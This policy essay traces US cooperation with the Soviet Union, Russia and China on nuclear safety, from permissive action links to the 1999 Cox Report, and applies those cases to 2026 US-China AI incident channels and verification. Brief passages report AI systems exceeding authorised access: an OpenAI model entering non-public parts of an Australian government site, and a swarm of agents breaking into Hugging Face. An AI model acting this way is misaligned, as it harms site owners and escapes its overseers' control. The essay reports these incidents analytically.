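The United States developed permissive action links (PALs) because it was worried about its own weapons. In December 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to keep the allies from using them. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist on the trip, pressed for a technical fix. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that officials feared "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or a deranged soldier trying to fire one. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO countries until there were plans to install locks. The early locks were simple switches that kept the arming signal from reaching the warhead until someone entered the right number.

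An American officer who fired a missile without orders might have started a war, and a Soviet one would have killed Americans, so Kennedy's officials wanted both countries' weapons to have locks. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a speech at an arms control conference at the University of Michigan. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash meetings, where scientists from both blocs had talked unofficially since 1957. Because McNaughton gave a speech rather than an offer of help, the Soviet government did not have to admit that its weapons needed locks, and Congress had nothing to approve.

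A general description of the lock was enough because Soviet engineers could build a combination switch themselves. The useful news was that the Americans thought the problem was serious and that their generals had accepted a lock. Fitting a lock so that nobody can bypass it depends on the particular warhead, and Soviet engineers knew their own warheads, so neither side had to show the other a weapon.

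The main objection was that safer weapons might lead to riskier practices. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union kept many of its warheads apart from its missiles, in the custody of the KGB. If Soviet leaders trusted their locks, they might mount the warheads and hold the missiles ready to fire. Suppose a lock removes nine-tenths of the chance that any one ready weapon goes off without orders. Having ten times as many ready weapons would cancel that benefit and make a false alarm more dangerous. Soviet missiles did go on higher alert later in the decade, but American missiles had done so first, and nobody has shown that locks caused the change. It is just as hard to say how much the speech hastened the Soviet locks.

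### Why complexity might matter

Ding argues that countries can share a simple safety technology by passing on the idea, but sharing a complex one requires direct contact between people. Someone who wants to explain how to keep a warhead from detonating in a fire must discuss its explosives and the arrangement of its parts, and the listener must reveal something about his own warhead to get useful advice. Part of the knowledge is tacit, so documents aren't enough. Scientists who have worked together before know which questions are safe to ask and can tell an honest question from a probing one. Without that experience, each government sees mainly the risk of losing secrets.

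By this reasoning, a PAL in 1994 was different from one in 1962. Later American locks sat deep inside the warhead and disabled it after a few wrong codes. The general idea had been public for decades, so a country that still asked for help presumably wanted the details, which were close to design information.

### How the Chinese and American laboratories met

China's request came through Agnew, who had pressed for the first locks and had run Los Alamos for most of the 1970s. At a Washington banquet in January 1979, he told the physicist Wang Ganchang that his interest was defense science, not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, later arranged for Agnew to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

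Hecker recounts that Agnew walked through the tunnels there in 1982, said he was interested in geology, and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyze. The kind of rock affects how strongly a test shakes the ground, so knowing it helps outsiders estimate the test's size. His hosts asked for help with PALs. When he passed the request on, the US Department of Energy answered that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. That was a weak reason. The treaty forbids handing over nuclear weapons and helping countries without them to build them. Sharing a lock does neither, and the treaty classes China as a nuclear-weapon state. Agnew thought the refusal very shortsighted.

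Both sides were gathering information. When five Americans toured Chinese weapons sites in 1990, only two were weapons scientists in the full sense, and the other three had ties to American intelligence analysis. Hecker calls their access extraordinary.

Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, wanted a regular program. In a May 1994 paper for the Energy Department, he and his colleagues concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its weapons safe because the designs had few safeguards. Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, meaning that an accidental detonation at one spot in the explosive could set off a significant nuclear explosion. The paper added that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If it had, American reluctance to do the same was protecting very little.

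That October, Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the home of the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads. While hosting him, CAEP carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur without telling him. He still came home convinced that the Chinese scientists were serious about cooperating, and he included weapon safety among the subjects he recommended to Washington.

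In effect, the government postponed deciding whether the laboratories could discuss weapon safety with their Chinese counterparts. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, authorized them to work together on arms control and nonproliferation, and left other subjects to be considered case by case. Weapon safety was not among the examples he gave. An oversight group from six parts of the government reviewed every contact. Hecker recalls that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker hoped that success with safeguards would eventually make it possible to discuss locks and warhead accidents.

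### What the lab-to-lab program did

Prindle (1998), who managed the China projects at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories, describes the program in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. She wrote a year before the scandal, when no one yet had a reason to defend the program. Officials on each side controlled the exchanges closely but did not take part in them. Each side paid its own costs, whereas the American program with Russia sent money to Russia. The two sides held their first workshops in 1996 and began joint projects the following year.

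The main project demonstrated how to guard nuclear material. To be sure nobody is stealing plutonium, a country has to measure what it has, control who enters the vault, and notice quickly when the records and the contents don't match. For one week in June 1998, scientists showed Chinese officials a complete system for doing this in a vault-type room near Beijing. The Chinese supplied the room, the nuclear material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied the sensors, the alarm display and the accounting software. Much of the system could also be used in a bank, and it could make theft from a Chinese vault harder without improving Chinese warheads.

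In August 1997, 18 CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours to Beijing for a workshop on export controls, the same week China issued new rules on exporting nuclear technology. The US embassy called the workshop the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

Each side also refused some requests. The Americans proposed recording the tremors from mining blasts in both countries, which would have helped distinguish such blasts from secret nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined, because the data might have let outsiders work out how powerful those tests had been. The Energy Department would not let Chinese visitors see the Nevada Test Site, although Americans had already toured Lop Nur. These refusals did not harm the program, and each side could protect what it cared about most while continuing with the rest.

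### The Cox Report and the W-88

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate the satellite launches that also led to new export rules. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with a document containing details of the W-88 submarine warhead. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously concluded that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, and that the thefts gave it design information "on a par with our own." They also believed that Chinese penetration of the laboratories "almost certainly continues today," according to the public version of their report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*.

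The committee noted that the CIA had decided the informant was working for Chinese intelligence, so Beijing may have wanted Washington to see the document. Nobody has convincingly explained why it would.

The best official judgment of what China gained from weapons espionage came out on April 21, 1999, a month before the public version of the Cox Report. Analysts from across the intelligence agencies and designers from the weapons laboratories traced where American information appeared in China's program, and a panel under a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, reviewed their work and agreed with it. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, which probably sped up its work on future weapons by steering it away from less promising designs. The analysts could not say how much of China's progress came from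 spying and how much from open publications, press leaks, contact with foreign scientists or China's own work. They saw no resulting change in the missiles China had deployed.

The accusation of espionage was right, but the committee claimed more about its effects than the evidence supported. Hecker reports that the panel thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. He adds that a recent history of China's nuclear tests by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang supports this view.

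Scholars at Stanford were harsher in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), which found that some important facts in the committee's own report were wrong and a number of its conclusions were unwarranted. Wolfgang Panofsky, who wrote the chapter on warheads, knew weapons physics well, but he had also spent two decades building ties with Chinese physicists.

It is unclear whether the exchanges leaked secrets. The analysts listed contact with American scientists among China's sources, but the W-88 document dated from 1988, years before the lab-to-lab program began. Earlier visits are harder to rule out as a source. Five Chinese weapons scientists toured Los Alamos in June 1988, including Yu Min, whom Hecker calls the father of China's hydrogen bomb, though nobody has shown that they learned anything classified there. A Livermore laboratory paper, *Cox report and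 the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), rejects the committee's suggestion that contacts in the program were uncontrolled. Livermore helped run the program, so its account alone would not settle the matter, but Prindle had described the same controls before anybody complained.

The careful assessment had little effect. President Clinton had already argued on April 7 that China had "at best, only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in 15 years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2000). Critics in Congress accused his administration of reacting slowly and playing down bad news. By June the Carnegie Endowment (1999) was complaining that the political uproar had buried the expert findings, and the Wen Ho Lee case kept the uproar going for another year. Members of the Jeremiah panel had also urged the government to weigh the value of laboratory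 contacts for safety and nonproliferation before giving them up. Hecker says officials and Congress ignored that advice entirely.

Both sides ended the program. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut all ties with the Energy Department's laboratories. Some of Beijing's anger came from the bombing of its Belgrade embassy on May 7, after which China suspended its arms control talks with Washington. The effects of the bombing and the theft accusations are impossible to separate for the first few months, but later events make it possible to distinguish them fairly well.

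### The letter nobody would sign

By late 2003 relations had recovered, and Secretary of State Colin Powell called them the best since President Nixon's visit. The attacks of September 11 had also given both governments a reason to worry about terrorists stealing nuclear material. In January 2004 Hecker met Hu Side, a former head of CAEP, and found him eager to resume work with Los Alamos. Hu was especially interested in protecting the 2008 Beijing Olympics.

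A senior American official had written to say that the Energy Department was willing to resume cooperation. Before cooperation resumed, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons work, insisted on a letter that also said past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, wanted to oblige him. Brooks could get agreement in the Bush administration on "legal" but not on "beneficial," because that would have contradicted the Cox Report, and by 2005 Cox was chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. After several attempts, Brooks told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

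Hu explained why they couldn't. Ordinary Chinese people had known little about the weapons program until the accusations appeared in the Chinese press, and many believed them. Even the friends and relatives of scientists whom the state had honored for building the bomb wondered whether those scientists had stolen it. The government held a gala and awarded medals to restore their reputations. Qian and Hu had both suffered personally, and the letter would have been an official American statement that their dealings with the laboratories had been honest.

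Qian did not ask Washington to withdraw the charge of espionage. A government can believe that a rival's spies stole a warhead design and also that a vault demonstration in 1998 was lawful and useful to both countries. The Bush and Obama administrations, which both favored resuming the exchanges but never signed, could have said so without giving up much. The 2015 pledge on hacking avoided this problem by not addressing past conduct.

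### What the two sides lost and what they rebuilt

Cooperation resumed with Chinese institutions that had not been accused. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, hosted another demonstration of safeguards in May 2005, which Brooks attended. Before the Olympics, Americans and Chinese improved the protection of 11 facilities that together held about 7 million curies of radioactive material, a very large amount, and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites. In 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security training center near Beijing, and it opened in 2016.

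The weapons scientists mostly took no part in the cooperation. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The rest looked after the weapons, and they wanted to work with Americans on basic science. Hecker thought this work might in time have led back to warhead safety, as it had in Russia, but the two sides never got that far.

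Americans also lost their view into CAEP while it was changing fastest. Its facilities were primitive when Hecker saw them in 1994. Since then it has built advanced X-ray machines, large lasers and supercomputers for studying warheads without testing them, and Hecker now judges it competitive in most of these technologies. China kept working with Russia's weapons institutes, mostly on weapons science and little on safety, so the break with the Americans did not isolate CAEP. In June 2020 its president was still writing to the Russian institutes about their long friendship.

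Whether the civilian work made China's weapons sites safer is uncertain. Hecker believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but he concedes that Americans do not know how much the military side adopted, because they lost their direct connection to it. The concession is safer to rely on, as he has a personal stake in the program's success and few outsiders have been able to check since 1999.

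Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005 and kept in touch with the weapons scientists from there. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarizes the joint work from 2014 to 2020, which dealt largely with nuclear and radiological terrorism. Chinese participants at first told Hecker that terrorism was a foreign problem, and it took several visits to persuade them to study it. A university could host such meetings because it was neither the accuser nor one of the accused laboratories.

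Hui Zhang wanted to go further, and in 2014 he proposed restarting the laboratory exchanges with the less sensitive activities, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). That did not happen, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, says that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Unofficial experts from both countries still meet. In July 2026, NTI brought them together at the training center, which the two governments had opened jointly ten years earlier.

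### Russian and American warhead scientists

In December 1994, the same year it left weapon safety out of its program with China, the United States signed an agreement with Russia to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Until 2007, scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories shared work on problems such as how the explosives in a warhead behave in a fire or a crash. This work was far more sensitive than information about coded switches or vault alarms.

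American and Russian scientists had already learned to work together before they discussed warhead safety. In 1988, American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether each side could check the other's compliance with a limit on the size of tests. The laboratory directors exchanged visits in 1992, and joint physics experiments followed. This work gave the scientists several years of practice in talking about weapons without giving away designs. In Ding's account, this experience is why the Russian exchange could cover complex methods and the Chinese one could not.

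There were at least two other reasons the United States treated Russia and China differently. Before the test ban treaty of 1996, the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China 45 or 46. Russians and Americans met as equals, so neither had much to learn about design from the other, but the Chinese would have learned more than the Americans from any serious talks. Governments will also accept more risk of leaks to prevent a disaster that looks close, and Russia frightened Washington more than China did. Russia's economy had collapsed, and the guards and scientists responsible for thousands of weapons were going unpaid. Hecker expected similar turmoil in China and did not find it.

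### Docking without showing the engines

The joint American and Soviet Apollo–Soyuz flight of July 1975 raised the same fear of lost technology, but the fear was handled differently. The two governments agreed on the flight in 1972, and their stated aim was to let each country's spacecraft rescue the other's crews. American critics worried that it would give Soviet engineers the methods that had put men on the Moon. They could not have known how well founded their general suspicion was, because the Farewell documents did not reach Washington until 1981.

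The Apollo and Soyuz engineers limited what each side had to disclose to the parts where the two spacecraft met, so neither side needed to explain its engines or guidance computers. They agreed on the dimensions of the docking ring, the forces it had to absorb, the radio frequencies and the crew procedures. Each country then built its own docking mechanism to those specifications, and the engineers tested the two together. The cabins held different air, nearly pure oxygen at low pressure in Apollo and close to ordinary air in Soyuz, so the Americans built a small airlock to connect them.

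For safety, the joint US–Soviet flight required more openness about one accident. Three Soviet cosmonauts had died in 1971 when their capsule lost its air on the way home, and NASA would not send Americans aboard a Soyuz without knowing why. Soviet engineers explained the accident, which Moscow would otherwise have kept largely to itself.

Apollo–Soyuz is weaker evidence about accusations than the other cases, since nobody had charged the Soviet space program with a particular theft. It does show that the complexity of a joint project depends partly on what the two sides choose to share. A Moon ship is far more complex than a nuclear lock, but the shared part was a docking ring, a set of radio frequencies and an airlock. The same method would not work for a problem inside a warhead, because each side wants to hide the dangerous part.

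### Complexity, politics or the state of relations?

| Episode | What the sides had to reveal | Earlier contact between the scientists | Relations at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALs, 1962 | An idea | Unofficial meetings since 1957 | Very bad | Shared |
| Apollo–Soyuz, 1972–1975 | How two parts fit together | Some | Good | Flown |
| US–Russian warhead safety, 1994–2007 | Behavior of warheads and explosives | Joint work since 1988 | Good, then cooler | Shared |
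| US–China weapon safety, 1990s | Probably warhead details | Visits, no joint work until 1997 | Mixed | Postponed |
| US–China safeguards, 1995–1999 | How to guard a vault | The same | Mixed, then bad | Shared, then stopped |
| US–China weapons laboratories, 2004–2008 | At first, safeguards and basic science | A decade of acquaintance | Good | Not resumed |

Ding's explanation fits the first four rows. The simple idea spread without close contact, the complex methods spread only where scientists had worked together, and the Chinese request fell between the two. The first row is debatable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) takes the PAL case as evidence that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, and the Pugwash meetings did give American scientists someone to tell. But a public speech would have reached Moscow without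 those meetings.

The theory does not explain the last two rows well. Guarding a vault is not very complex, and the scientists knew each other better than ever after the June 1998 demonstration, yet the work stopped within a year. By 2004 the people who wanted to resume had known each other for ten years. If complexity and contact had determined whether the laboratories cooperated, they would have at least resumed the safeguards work they had already done together.

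The general state of relations is a weaker explanation. The United States described its nuclear weapon locks to the Soviet Union during one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War. The first Chinese and American workshops took place around the time of the 1996 Taiwan crisis, when China fired missiles into the sea near the island and the United States sent two aircraft carriers. In 2004 relations were excellent, but the weapons laboratories still couldn't resume cooperation. Relations do matter over longer periods, as the recent loss of official contact on nuclear security suggests, but they can't explain why cooperation stopped or resumed in a particular year.

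Domestic politics better explains why cooperation stopped. In 1962 nobody had to win a vote or defend a program. In 1999 a Republican Congress was looking for failures in a Democratic president's China policy, and the laboratory exchanges were easy to portray as one. Afterward no administration of either party would say in writing that the exchanges had been worthwhile. Chinese politics also mattered, since Qian was defending his own reputation. But politics alone doesn't explain why the same two governments cooperated on civilian safeguards from 2004 on.

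The difference seems to be whom the accusation named. The Cox committee accused CAEP of profiting from theft and the American laboratories of letting it happen, and those were the institutions that would have had to work together. The civilian institute in Beijing had not been a target, and it was working with Americans again within about five years. In the Russian case, the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow for nine years, in February 1994, ten months before the warhead agreement. In 2001 it arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, and Washington expelled about 50 Russian diplomats, but the warhead exchange continued. Ames and Hanssen had sold mainly the names of agents and American intelligence methods, and nobody blamed either country's warhead scientists for that.

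## What do these cases imply for US–China talks on AI safety?

The old cases suggest that Washington and Beijing can cooperate on AI safety while accusing each other, if they start with measures that reveal little, such as accident warnings. Twelve days after US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, the United States proposed that each government warn the other of serious AI incidents, and within a week both had announced a channel for these warnings. Neither has said who will answer a warning or what should trigger one. Agreements that limit what each side builds would be much harder to reach, because checking compliance could expose the secrets the accusations are about.

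### From Beijing in May to Shenzhen in November

Fear of hacking revived the talks. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call this the turning point. The two governments had met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted to trade.

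| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 14 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says at the Beijing summit that the two sides will set up an AI protocol |
| May 19 | China's Foreign Ministry confirms that Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue |
| September 8 | The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models |
| September 20 | Bessent proposes an alert system for AI incidents |
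| September 24–26 | Xi visits the White House, and the two governments announce an incident channel |
| November 16 | Washington tightens its controls on AI chips |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss military AI |

*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the May protocol was meant to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. The Chinese announcement, in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026), was broader and vaguer, and covered developing AI as well as governing it.

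On September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on chips or chipmaking machines, which Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive but left out the American proposal.

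At the White House on September 24, Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two days later, both governments announced the incident channel and another AI dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details.

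Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also looser, because a person can be "involved" by approving, with one click, a list of targets that a program chose. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

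News reports through the end of November mention no separate session of the AI dialogue planned for that month. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why the accusation did not stop the talks

The 1999 accusation named the weapons laboratories that were working together, and their exchanges ended. In 2026 an agreement followed the accusation within weeks, partly because the September advisory named companies, while the negotiators are treasury and trade officials. Reaching the agreement did not require anyone from DeepSeek to join the talks, or anyone to sign a statement that DeepSeek had behaved well.

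Both governments also had other reasons to want a successful summit, as they did before the hacking pledge of 2015. Their tariff truce and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths were both due to expire on November 10. The agreement was also easy to make, because a promise to set up a channel requires almost no effort until somebody has to use it.

The first of these advantages will shrink as the talks become more useful. A serious incident with a Chinese model would probably involve one built by Alibaba, Moonshot or another of the accused companies. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that American officials meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. They would then be seeking help from companies that other parts of their government want to sanction, and sanctions might make it illegal for American laboratories to deal with those companies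 at all.

Domestic politics could also end the talks, as it helped end the laboratory exchanges in 1999. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, so from January President Trump will face a Congress run by the other party, as President Clinton did then. An exchange of testing methods with a country accused of stealing American models would be easy to attack, especially as members of both parties have sponsored bills against distillation.

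### An alert about what, and to whom?

The two governments use different names for their talks. China calls them an AI dialogue, while the White House calls them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and says the two leaders agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If "superintelligence" had its usual meaning among researchers, the channel would cover no model that companies sell today, which is surely not what Bessent means.

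EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what either side should do after a warning. It describes a case that shows why the threshold matters. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. Had the site been Chinese, officials in Beijing might well have mistaken the model for an American spy agency's program.

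*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, researchers at the think tank IAPS, proposes counting only events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an urgent large-scale response. This definition would keep trivial reports out of the channel, but it would also leave out the Australian case. Since one purpose of the channel is to prevent misunderstandings, a better rule might add any case in which one country's AI system enters another country's government computers without permission, even if it does no damage. Governments would exempt their own spies, so silence after an intrusion would suggest espionage.

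Karson and Koh suggest staffing the talks with both diplomats and technicians. The State Department would lead for the United States, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests new models. For China, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews models before their release. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because Beijing usually cuts off military contacts first in a quarrel.

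The record of past hotlines is the main reason to doubt that the channel would work in an emergency. After the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days, according to War on the Rocks. When a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001, China's Foreign Ministry kept the American ambassador waiting for 12 hours. The defense ministries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. An AI program that is breaking into hospitals or banks could do most of its damage before anyone answered the call.

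These failures might not recur in an AI accident. In each, Beijing refused to answer to show its anger at Washington. If criminals steal a model or a company loses control of one, both governments may be equally alarmed, and neither gains by refusing to answer. Karson and Koh would therefore exclude from the channel attacks that one state blames on the other, and would have the operators exchange routine messages so that they know one another before a crisis. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), argues that the channel requires both sides to recognize shared vulnerabilities but doesn't require them to trust each other first.

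A second IAPS proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren), would put the channel inside a standing body that also agrees on definitions, shares information routinely and reviews incidents afterward. The body is modeled on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from the two countries discuss encounters at sea. That agreement has lasted, which supports the proposal, but China canceled its meetings in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. So regular meetings make a dialogue easier to restart but don't protect it from disputes over other issues.

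### Why inspections can make a deal impossible

Unlike an alert channel, a promise not to build something has to be checked. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why rivals seldom make such promises. States spend about 2.2 percent of the world's output on their militaries. Two rivals could both arm less, keep the same balance of power and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

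States refuse arms control deals because of the transparency–security trade-off. A deal has to be transparent enough for inspectors to catch cheating, but secure enough that what they learn doesn't give their side too large an advantage. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also shows inspectors how to attack it. If every inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much, the two sides cannot make a deal, however much money it would save them.

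Coe and Vaynman set this out in a model with two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each round, arming in secret costs k and succeeds with probability λ. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished. S is what the deal saves the two sides together, and τ is the chance that the watching state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A number δ, slightly below 1, makes the next round count for less than this one. A deal that relies on spying alone, with no inspections, can hold only if

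δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward a cheater would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain.

For example, with δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 2 and G = 5, the deal holds if τ is at least 31 percent. If spies would notice only one attempt in ten, that is too few, and the two states need inspectors. Peace is worth 10 in total in this example. Suppose that in a conflict the watching state would get 6 and the inspected state 2. If inspections taught the watching state enough to get 9 from a conflict, it would break any deal that gave it less than 9. That would leave at most 1 for the inspected state, which would do better to keep the inspectors out and get 2 by fighting.

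Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three rivalries that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had no weapons program to hide but feared that Washington would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction helped convince others that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might have revealed how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections.

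Most of the superpowers' Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own, and the two sides agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where these would reveal little. Coe and Vaynman attribute domestic opposition largely to the trade-off between inspection and security, since hawks demand more inspection than the other side can safely accept. That seems right for treaties that states never made. It explains the program's end in 1999 less well, because the guarded-vault demonstration near Beijing had revealed very little.

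### What a check on AI would expose

Some limits on AI could be checked from a distance, much as battleships can be counted. Satellites can see a data center that uses as much electricity as a city, so a limit on total computing power might need few inspectors. But from outside, a data center training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Spies could therefore help check a limit on the size of data centers but not one on the kind of model a company trains.

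Testing finished Chinese models is mostly harmless because the strongest are open-weight, so American testers can download and examine them without asking anyone. CAISI published such a study of DeepSeek's models in 2025. Chinese testers can't do the same with closed American models. If they were given access, even only to what any user sees, a thorough safety test might involve as many questions as the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers asked when they distilled o1, and the developer could hardly tell testing from distillation.

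Safety testers need only a score, not the answers a copier would use, so a neutral institute, perhaps in Singapore, could get around this problem by putting the questions to the model, publishing how often it gave dangerous help, and deleting the text. It would work much like the facility where Fujitsu's engineers read IBM's code. The developer could still submit a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells, so the institute would also need to compare the two.

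Inspecting how a company trained its model would reveal much more, because training records, code and data contain the kind of know-how that Linwei Ding took from Google. An inspector who could read the weights could also copy the model. No American company would allow that today, and Chinese companies that publish their weights would still want to keep their training methods private.

The Shenzhen pledge on military AI may be the hardest to check. Confirming that a human approved a strike would mean examining an army's command system, which no government will show a rival. The pledge can still be useful, because each government has its own reasons not to let a program start a war. But if either government comes to think that waiting for a human would make it lose a battle, it will have little reason to believe the other's assurance.

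### Sorting safety topics by what they reveal

CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* says that the two governments can cooperate without sharing model weights, source code, classified data or military procedures. Withholding these rules out the worst leaks but doesn't settle whether to share moderately sensitive information. MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with hacking, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They propose exchanging methods of testing for and reducing these dangers. How much each exchange reveals depends on how detailed it is.

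| Topic | What sharing would reveal | What rivals could share |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | That a model failed, and something about its abilities | Basic facts, once they agree on a trigger |
| Protection of weights | Little from general practice, a great deal from a real laboratory's defenses | Principles, not floor plans |
| Test methods | How each side measures danger, and possibly the dangerous knowledge itself | Procedures, but few actual questions |
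| Alignment techniques | Training know-how that also makes models more useful | Published work and ways of monitoring models |
| Dangerous capabilities | How to cause the harm | That the danger exists, and how to defend against it |

Incident alerts usually reveal little, but they would reveal more in the most serious incidents. In July a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If they had attacked Chinese computers, a useful warning would have had to describe what OpenAI's agents could do. A warning that criminals had stolen an American model's weights would be even more sensitive, because Beijing would learn that a copy was for sale. Washington might hesitate to send that warning, though Karson and Koh want the channel to cover such cases.

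Protecting model weights from theft resembles guarding plutonium, the main subject of the laboratory exchanges in the 1990s. Advice such as keeping few copies, limiting who can open them and watching for unusual transfers would help any laboratory protect its weights without making its models more capable. Chinese laboratories would benefit less, because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights and so have less to guard. American spies might also prefer that Chinese laboratories stay easy to break into. But a criminal group with an unpublished model would threaten both countries, and Bessent's protocol of May addressed that danger.

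Bessent said in New York on November 10 that the two sides would next trade best practices for evaluating models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Describing a test procedure reveals little. The description could include how long testers try to get forbidden help from a model, whether they first remove its safeguards, and what result stops a release. Sharing the test questions is riskier, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains hints on how to make one. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to pass.

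CSIS wants each government to test any AI that advises on nuclear or crisis decisions for a tendency to escalate and for bias about particular countries. Here too, the two governments could safely tell each other that they run such tests, but neither would want to admit that its advisory program tends to recommend attacking first.

Alignment techniques, which are meant to make a model do what its developers and users intend, are the least clear case. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer, but it is also a better product and a better weapon component. Researchers already publish much of this work, and describing how to detect when a model deceives its users adds little to anyone's capabilities. Discussing how to secure open-weight models would serve both sides, since Americans also build on Chinese ones. Anyone who downloads such a model can strip out its safeguards, and MacCarthy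 and Schonander call keeping these models secure an unsolved technical problem.

The two countries should mostly avoid sharing details of dangerous capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, calls Chinese access to the most capable American models "politically radioactive." But Americans can share some results without revealing the method. If Mythos finds a flaw in software that hospitals in both countries use, for example, they can give everyone the fix. Telling Beijing roughly how capable such a model is might also weaken the motive for theft that Lohn described, though it might instead increase Beijing's alarm.

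### Keeping safety apart from trade

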